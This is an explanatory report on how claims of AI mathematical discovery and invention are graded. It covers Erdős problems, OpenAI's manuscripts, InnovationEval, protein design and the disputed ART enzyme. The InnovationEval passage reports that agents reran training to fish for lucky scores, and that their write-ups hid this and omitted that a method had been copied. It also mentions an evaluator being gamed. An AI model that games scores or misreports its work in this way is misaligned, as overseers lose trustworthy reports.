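Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, grade each result twice, once for the AI's contribution and once for mathematical significance. They took the idea of levels from driving automation but thought mathematics needed at least two dimensions. They use the grades for their own work with Aletheia, which runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the attempts run out. All three parts work in ordinary language, without Lean.

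The contribution grade is a letter:

- **H, primarily human:** people produce the core mathematics, and the AI does at most minor work, such as a literature search or routine proofs that the authors could have supplied.
- **C, collaboration:** people and AI both contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous:** the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

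The significance grade is a number from 0 to 4. The table gives the criterion for each grade and shows where the team placed its own results.

| Significance | Criterion | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | Suitable for a student contest or doctoral exercise | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a research paper | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
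| 2, publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal | Complexity bounds; arithmetic volumes | Generalization of problem 1051; independence polynomials | Eigenweights |
| 3, major advance | Published in one of the top five general journals | None | None | None |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance | None | None | None |

The paper is inconsistent about one placement. Its text also lists Erdős problem 935 as A0, but its summary table omits the problem, and the team's other paper classifies it as a rediscovery of a published result.

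The best result in the A column concerns eigenweights, a family of constants in arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights but had no general formula. One of the mathematicians asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one type of group, then of two more, and it answered correctly each time with methods from a field they didn't know well. Although people posed all three questions and wrote the paper, the result gets an A because the letter depends only on who produced the core mathematics. By contrast, a system has to choose its own subsidiary questions to reach level 4 on King's scale for research in general.

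The boundary between H and C is also debatable. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, the result counts as H, even if the research might never have happened otherwise. Mathematicians treat one another similarly, usually thanking a colleague for a helpful remark rather than offering co-authorship. But this means that AI can have considerable influence on results graded H without the grade showing it.

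Feng, Trinh and colleagues deliberately made level 2 wide enough to cover nearly everything professional mathematicians publish, from very minor papers to extremely influential ones, so that nobody has to rank human work. They warn that an A2 result therefore doesn't show that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. A drawback of level 3 is that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year, so even a result that every expert admires can't meet the journal criterion until long after its announcement.

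The team proposes a "human-AI interaction card" so that outsiders can check the letter grade. It lists what people asked, what the AI answered and where to find the full record. But a card covers only the project that succeeded. The eigenweights paper, for example, grew out of a wider test on research-level problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of them.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

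Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom started an online catalogue of them in 2023. "Open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open and counted what remained after each check.

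| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Answers not found in earlier literature | 4 |
| Answers significant enough for a research paper on their own | 0 |

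The mathematicians couldn't have read answers to all 700 problems, so they needed Aletheia's checker, but it wasn't reliable. Of the 200 answers it passed that people could grade, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the other 488 problems, so the number of correct answers it rejected is unknown.

The number fell from 63 to 13 because the other 50 answers were valid only for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend, and that often made the problem trivial. Aletheia hadn't been given the catalogue's conventions for technical terms, and where the wording was ambiguous, it tended to pick the interpretation that was easiest to answer. Lean would not have caught this, since it would accept a valid proof of the wrong interpretation.

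Searching the literature was the longest and hardest step. At one point the team believed it had nine new answers, but the number fell as outside experts found earlier solutions. Two of the final four answer only part of a problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. The team considers only the fourth, for problem 1051, to be slightly non-trivial. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think later generalized it into a publishable paper.

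The model found new answers to four of the 700 problems, a success rate of about 0.6%. That rate is out of date, because the model was weaker than the one Google DeepMind had a month later and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The sequence of checks is still the best available template for interpreting newer claims, because a headline number could refer to any row of the table.

### Solutions that already existed

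Nine of Aletheia's 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. For five, Aletheia itself found the published solution. For the other four, it seems to have worked out answers that people later found in print. The answer to Problem 1089 follows from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't realize they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

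The team read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied these four solutions. But the model may have absorbed a solution, or a hint of one, during training, which the logs would not record. Feng, Trinh and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". It means that the solutions may not have been new even to Aletheia.

The team concludes that the problems Aletheia solved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. It also considers it plausible that people had already discovered even the answers that still look new, but never published them because they seemed too minor. In the team's experience, human mathematicians rarely duplicate one another in this way. A project that attempts every problem on a list will find the easy ones that experts never bothered with.

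OpenAI had run into the same difficulty earlier. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE, Kevin Weil, then its vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already published. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately describes the work as locating earlier solutions to ten problems. This is useful because mathematicians have wasted effort on problems that others had already solved, but a literature search gets an H on Google DeepMind's scale.

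A new theorem can also have a proof that relies on existing ideas. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, then unreleased, each with a Lean proof. Mathematicians who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had said that no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. The Lean proofs remain valid, but the two results are less novel than the announcement suggested.

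### What a budget and a denominator add

OpenAI said that each of the ten results had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If OpenAI tried ten problems, the model is remarkably strong. If it tried a thousand, the model is still useful, but a mathematician who gives it a favourite problem should not expect a solution.

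Having outsiders choose the problems is one way to fix the total against which an AI's successes are counted. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test called First Proof. Experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

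*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Any solution had to be worthy of a high-level journal if a person produced it. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a fixed budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and has to deliver a proof or disproof in Lean.

Five models took the test before the benchmark's launch in September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, it solved five.

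| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two solutions in the official run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each solved problem. Including the extra attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or over $44,000 each. Reporting only the cost of the successful attempts would have made the official solutions look about 40 times cheaper than they were.

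Repeated attempts also show how much success depends on luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time but failed most attempts on 548 and 571, and all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. If a company announced a proof of problem 571 without mentioning the failures, readers would not know that its model solves the problem only occasionally.

AI could solve more of these problems than the 3% score suggests. A model that finds a correct argument but runs out of money while translating it into Lean scores zero. The models also had no internet access, only an offline library of papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many through a single release by OpenAI.

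The 3% is also not directly comparable with Aletheia's 0.6%. Aletheia attempted every open problem in the catalogue, including the forgotten easy ones, and none of its four new answers deserved a paper. Astra attempted only problems that Bloom considered significant, so each of its solutions matters much more.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model, roughly 4,000, and said it had published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family settles one problem, the claimed success rate is about 9%. The true rate could be lower if some proofs fail, or higher if OpenAI left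 out correct but minor results.

Many, but not all, of the proofs come with Lean versions. OpenAI acknowledged that the unformalized results could contain errors and promised to correct them publicly. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that authors withdrew or amended several papers within days. The collection includes claims about some of the best-known problems in the subject, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims at the time of release, and they often take months or years to review major results.

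Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton confirmed the results. That seems to overstate the group's role. International Business Times Australia reports that the group spoke of solutions to "hundreds" of open questions but did not endorse the findings. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the group called the release the start of a process because people still need time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics.

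Some of the papers make that hard. A mathematician quoted by Information Age looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one high-profile result, and the answer was that it was "a serious hallucination". That answer is poor evidence either way, because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model and its answer was an opinion that didn't identify a specific error a mathematician could check.

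The human contribution is uncertain too. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would earn most of them an A, but it described a few exceptions. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the result related to the Riemann hypothesis didn't follow the standard procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability. OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recommends treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can replicate it. A long prompt could contain a lot of mathematics, and interaction cards with the full prompts would show whether these did.

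### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form in finite time. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

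OpenAI later published the paper and a Lean formalization. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim is narrower than the announcement and that OpenAI will not claim the prize. Early reports, including Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, treated the problem as solved. A month later, Information Age described the result more cautiously as a claimed solution of one case. The Lean proof is strong evidence that the formal theorem is true, but experts in fluid equations have to compare the theorem with the prize question to determine whether it answers it.

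The dispute over credit shows why the contribution grade needs its own evidence. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem with Anthropic's models, using an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed. According to Scientific American, on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, a simpler version without friction, can break down, and they checked the proof in Lean. They allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to complete the solution. OpenAI denies this.

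Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes the work to 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. If that direction included essential ideas from anyone, at OpenAI or elsewhere, the result would be a C, even if every agent then worked alone. The proof's correctness and significance don't depend on who contributed the ideas. Google DeepMind's team gives the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, as an example of level 4, so a full solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would probably be level 4 too.

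### What would count as autonomous discovery

A result with a high significance grade and an A might still not count as autonomous discovery, because mathematicians do more than prove theorems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) separately mention the hopes that AI will help solve major open problems and that it will autonomously discover new mathematical concepts. They also picture AI agents exploring a vast structure of formal proofs, of which only "small ribbons" suit human understanding. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) sets a different standard, arguing that the core of research is recognizing which questions matter and which ideas are genuinely new.

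Solving major problems is the standard that AI systems have the best claim to meet. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques helped solve other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. This influence is better evidence of significance than a company's description, because it depended on other mathematicians finding the ideas useful. The disproof alone is good evidence that AI has passed the stricter version of OpenAI's level 4, "come up with new innovations", at least in mathematics.

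The evidence that AI has invented new concepts is much weaker. Applying an existing field to an unexpected problem takes originality, but it isn't the same as inventing a concept that later mathematicians build on. In February, Feng, Trinh and colleagues attributed their successes to clever technical manipulation and wide knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call genuine creativity. Later models have produced far more significant results, but it may take years to find out whether any of the 722 manuscripts contains a lasting concept.

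People also chose the questions in all of these cases. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the Clay Mathematics Institute selected Navier–Stokes for its prize, and OpenAI gave its model the list of 4,000. The nearest exception is a small one from mathematicians' work generalizing Aletheia's answer to problem 1051. They asked Gemini Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization", and it proposed one with a rough argument for it, which the mathematicians then extended and proved. A fairer test of this ability would let a system pose its own questions, publish all of them, and count how many of the questions other mathematicians choose to work on.

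## Testing for invention in machine learning, biology and engineering

Outside mathematics, an inventor usually cannot offer a proof, so somebody has to build the invention, test whether it works and compare it with what already exists. Engineers and patent examiners judged inventions this way long before any developer credited an AI system with one, and their criteria help explain what the newer tests measure.

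### Criteria that predate AI

Genrich Altshuller, a Soviet engineer who studied tens of thousands of patents, sorted inventions into five levels by how much they change an existing system and how far the inventor has to look for the solution.

| Level | What the inventor does | Where the solution comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1, routine improvement | Adjusts an existing design | The inventor's own speciality |
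| 2, minor improvement | Changes part of a system to remove a known drawback | The same industry |
| 3, major improvement | Changes the system substantially | Other industries |
| 4, new concept | Replaces the principle on which the system works | Science that the field had not used |
| 5, discovery | Creates a new kind of system | A newly discovered phenomenon |

On Altshuller's scale, thicker insulation on a wall is a level 1 invention, and the laser is a common example of level 5. He placed about three quarters of patented inventions at the two lowest levels and well under 1% at the highest. The claim that an AI system "can invent" is therefore modest if it means that the system can produce inventions like those in most patents.

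Altshuller also linked the levels to the number of attempts an inventor would need by trial and error, from about ten at level 1 to hundreds of thousands or more at level 5. Both measures suit AI systems poorly. A language model is trained on data from many industries, so it may need little effort to borrow a solution from another industry. A program can also easily make hundreds of thousands of attempts if a computer can score each one. An AI result could therefore reach a high level without the ingenuity a person would have needed.

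Patent law sets a lower bar than Altshuller's upper levels, but defines it more precisely. To be patented, an invention has to be useful, new and non-obvious. An examiner checks that it is new by comparing it with the "prior art", which is roughly everything that was public before the application. The examiner also considers whether a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found the invention obvious. Earlier failed attempts by others are evidence that it was not obvious. Under American law, it doesn't matter how the inventor got the idea, so a lucky accident counts as much as years of reasoning.

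The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea "psychologically" creative if it is new to the person who has it, and "historically" creative if nobody has had it before. Testers can check a model for psychological creativity by giving it a problem whose solution it has never seen, and they don't have to search everyone else's work to do so.

AI tests use these criteria unevenly. Nearly all measure some form of usefulness, because a program or a laboratory can score it. Some require an idea that is new to the model, and expert reviewers judge something close to non-obviousness when they decide whether a paper contributes enough. None of the best-known tests uses Altshuller's levels. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks, gives separate scores for how much an agent's method differs from earlier ones and how much it improves on the best known result. Scoring novelty separately is useful,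 but a method can be different without being inventive. *ResearchGym* (2026) warns that superficial novelty can fool AI judges, whose ratings also correlate poorly with how well ideas work in practice.

### Withholding a known invention

One way to test for invention is to give a model a problem that humans solved with an invention the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of this kind. The withheld invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Researchers published it in early 2026, too late for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to have learned about it in training.

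Each model had to develop a new post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its initial training. It had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments (a GPU is a processor used to train AI). It had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until it succeeded or gave up.

Epoch AI then compared the agent's improvement over a strong existing method with SDPO's. If the existing method scored 50, SDPO scored 60 and the agent's technique scored 51.5, the agent would have achieved 15% of SDPO's gain (1.5/10).

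GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training significantly slower. The part of the technique that the task allowed achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain at similar running times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported improvements. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing,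 and Sol's didn't mention them.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms did little or already existed. A reader who relied on the write-ups would have credited both agents with an invention. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of an agent's research, which makes the agent less useful.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account of the work didn't mention SDPO, but it had searched the task's code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments with negative results. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still fell short of the original result.

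These additional runs make the 15% figure harder to interpret. If a model can't match SDPO when it has the paper, a low score without the paper doesn't show whether the model lacked a good idea or failed to carry one out. The runs also show how a system could do well without inventing anything, by remembering the answer or combining old methods. InnovationEval's score measures usefulness, so researchers had to read the model's code and reasoning to establish that a method was new even to the model. The test requires considerable autonomy because the agent does the whole project alone, but people chose the problem and the measure of success.

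The test also relies on a single withheld invention, and agents might do much better or worse on a different one. SDPO is an unusual case because it is a published success, and the comparison leaves out human teams that used similar resources and found nothing. An agent could fall far short of SDPO and still do as well as most researchers would with 3,000 GPU-hours. To find out, Epoch AI would need to give several human teams the same task and resources.

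Each invention is also usable in the test only until it appears in new models' training data. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the evaluation, which will require a steady supply of recent inventions.

### Review by researchers who worked on the same question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses expert reviewers because a numerical target can't measure whether an agent asked the right subsidiary questions or drew a sensible conclusion. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference, a method the researchers call "shadow evaluation".

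One question concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data have changed from the kind it was built for. The questions contained no hints about promising approaches. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credits for experiments, and internet access. The original findings weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look them up.

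The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6. The personas paper also received 3 out of 4 for originality, which shows that a paper can be original without answering its question.

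The agents' main weakness was judgment. They proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors' early ideas, then rejected them after small experiments that couldn't have shown whether they were right. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The data agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal would help, which its reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

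The agents had an AI reviewer assess their drafts in about fifteen rounds, and it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. But the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. One possible reason is that the AI reviewer listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

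The agents were more honest than those in InnovationEval. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the results contradicted them. The difference may be because these agents had no single score to raise, or because they used a different model.

The original authors are unusually qualified reviewers, since they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is much noisier. NeurIPS ran its review process twice with different committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that is accepted.

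However, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. That preference is a less likely reason for the rejections because the agents' hypotheses were similar to the reviewers' own. GPT-5.6 Sol, run with OpenAI's harness on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, so Opus 4.8 and its harness were probably not the only cause. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, especially on incremental research that needs less creativity.

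Shadow evaluations test novelty and significance more directly than benchmarks do. They also test how independently an agent can carry out a project, although people supply the question. A system could pass without inventing anything, because conferences also accept careful studies that apply known methods to new data. To test for invention, reviewers should state which idea was new and whether a skilled researcher would have found it obvious.

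### Letting a score select programs

Some engineering problems need no reviewer because a computer can measure how well each solution works. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known system for such problems. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. Language models propose changes to the program, the evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve bases further changes on the promising ones. This resembles natural selection, except that the models' changes are more likely to help than random mutations.

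AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice needs 49 (7 × 7). Saving one multiplication matters because the saving compounds when a program splits a large grid into smaller ones and applies the method repeatedly. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule for its data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

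The scheduling rule has stronger evidence of usefulness because it works in a real system, but there is more evidence that the multiplication method was inventive. Mathematicians had studied the multiplication problem for 56 years, and under patent law's reasoning, their failure to find the improvement suggests that it wasn't obvious. Outsiders had no chance to try the scheduling problem, which was internal to Google.

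Later systems apply the same method to AI software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems Kirgis and colleagues list, modifies the code of coding agents and keeps versions based on their benchmark scores. Autoresearch, released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2026, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and runs a short test after each change. For both systems, people must first decide what to improve and how to measure it.

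Selecting programs by score tests their usefulness, as the evaluator defines it. It tests novelty only if people compare the winning program with the best existing one. The system needs little autonomy, even if the search runs for weeks without interruption, because people decide how to turn a vague problem into a measurable one. Such a system would be at level 3 at most on King's scale for scientific research.

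A system could raise its score without inventing anything by adjusting a few constants thousands of times, which would usually count as routine improvement on Altshuller's scale. It could also exploit a flaw in the evaluator. For example, if a scheduling evaluator counted only the jobs that finish, a program could score well by refusing difficult ones. Running the program in practice would expose this flaw, so deployment is a valuable second test even when the score looks objective.

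### Testing designed proteins in a laboratory

In biology, a computer's score for a design only predicts whether it will work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by attaching to a target, so designing a binder is an early step in developing some drugs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made Claude's proteins and tested whether they attached.

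For each target, Claude chose where the binder should attach and used publicly available protein-design programs to generate candidates. It then refined them on a computer and selected 30 for the laboratory. Staff approved access requests, maintained the computing infrastructure and ordered the proteins, but gave no scientific guidance once a session had started.

| Model | How it worked | Maximum computing | Designs that bound |
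|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 GPU-hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 12,500 GPU-hours | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A separate 24-hour session for each target | 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic compares these success rates with 10–15% for typical protein-design campaigns, a range it calculated from a public database. The campaigns in that database had different targets, so the comparison is only approximate. Mythos Preview did better when it worked on one target at a time, but this doesn't show that focusing on one target was the reason. Those sessions also allowed more than twice as much computing per target and included two extra targets.

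Overall, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because its laboratory results were inconclusive. The 14 successes are less impressive than the success rates for individual designs, because if each design had a 12.5% chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder about 98% of the time (1 − 0.875^30). Targets vary greatly in difficulty, though, and the probability is lower for hard ones. None of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, had confirmed binding.

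Results on the same target are better evidence. In an earlier competition run by Adaptyv Bio, 3.7% of the entries for a protein called RBX1 bound to it. Mythos Preview's rate was 40%, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner among the competition's 245 entries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the headline figures are Anthropic's own, but testing by outside laboratories makes them more credible than a computer prediction would be.

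The experiment is strong evidence of usefulness in a narrow sense, because the proteins physically attach to their targets. It is also good evidence of autonomy within a well-defined task. But the people who set it up chose the targets and gave Claude instructions of roughly 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is about the length of a short book and could contain much of the expertise that a specialist would otherwise supply. Adaptyv Bio describes a fuller loop in which an AI system also learns from laboratory data and designs again, but Claude's designs went to the laboratory only after its sessions had finished.

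The evidence for invention is weaker. Anthropic required Claude to check that its designs were original and included two recent targets to reduce the chance that it would rely on known answers. But a new protein sequence is easy to produce, and the general method for designing binders already existed. American patent law can treat an invention as obvious if a skilled person had a reason to try it and a reasonable expectation of success. Specialists using the same public programs could reasonably expect some of their designs to bind. A system could therefore pass this test by operating existing tools well, which is probably level 1 or 2 on Altshuller's scale.

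Some individual designs may deserve more credit. Several expert groups had struggled with TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation. Opus 4.8 designed binders for it, some of which bound the human, monkey and mouse versions. By patent law's reasoning, the experts' difficulty suggests this success was less obvious. But Anthropic acknowledges that designing a binder is only the first step toward a drug and that small binders aren't a standard type of medicine.

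### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic made a larger claim about autonomy and novelty a month later, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026). The paper credits Claude with finding a biological system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. The discovery of CRISPR began when researchers noticed unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA.

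Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search databases of genetic sequences for interesting new ones. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 relevant genes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, and picked 20 to examine more closely, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

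One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a series of short DNA repeats next to a reverse transcriptase gene and the gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Earlier studies had already identified the reverse transcriptase. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the new part was supposed to be the combination of the enzyme gene with the repeats and the unknown protein.

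Laboratory work confirmed only part of what ART might do. When Anthropic's scientists put the repeated DNA into *E. coli*, it produced small RNA molecules. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they haven't shown that the supposed reverse transcriptase works as an enzyme or uses those RNA molecules. Nobody has shown that ART can edit genes. The claim for ART rests on novelty, with no demonstrated use, unlike the protein experiment, which demonstrated usefulness but gave limited evidence of invention.

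That novelty was soon disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years but had not yet published their findings. They had used Anthropic's models regularly for the past three years and, he told Zimmer in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, had shared key findings with Anthropic in the process. The shared material included drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. Mestre worries that Anthropic used it to train later models.

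Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said that Claude's key contribution was to identify the RNA array and the associated protein. Mestre said that his group had found both more than a year earlier.

Both accounts could be true. Patent examiners generally compare an invention with public knowledge, so Mestre's confidential drafts wouldn't normally count against ART's novelty. But ART wasn't historically new by Boden's definition if Mestre's group had already found it, even if they hadn't published. Claude's discovery would still be psychologically creative if Claude found ART without help from their work. If Claude used their findings, even indirectly, the discovery would be neither historically new nor psychologically creative.

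Credit for the discovery depends on what Claude received and from whom. The similarity between the two findings can't settle this, because different groups often discover the same thing independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Zimmer reports that Anthropic's scientists did not describe their precise prompts. If they asked for interesting reverse transcriptases, they left the important step to Claude, but if they asked for reverse transcriptases beside repeated DNA, they supplied much of that step themselves.

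The five example enzymes, the papers available to the agents, or a scientist's choice of which of the 20 candidates to pursue could also have narrowed the search. It is unclear who found one important piece of evidence, a 2022 experiment whose data show the RNA molecules during infection. The Insider reports that Anthropic credits the AI with finding it, while Perfil says the company's team turned to the data and detected the molecules. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data.

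A useful record would contain the full prompts, the examples, the materials each agent opened, the candidates it rejected and every human decision between the search and the announcement. It would let outsiders check the claim of "high-level direction", but it couldn't rule out that Claude drew on something it had learned in training. To check for that, an independent auditor could search the training data for distinctive passages and sequences from Mestre's drafts, without either side having to publish confidential material.

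## Levels of automation in AI research itself

AI companies can keep the kind of record that the enzyme dispute lacked, because their researchers now do much of their work through agents, and the prompts and actions are logged. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used internal records to estimate how much their models contribute to AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. Both are watching for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor with little or no human help. Direct evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI development has to come from inside the companies because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks can't show it.

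An estimate of AI's role in AI research can measure the share of the work that AI does or how much faster the research goes. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, hosted in July 2025, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D as automation. The scale that Anthropic has adopted measures the share of the work instead.

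### Epoch AI's task list and ratings

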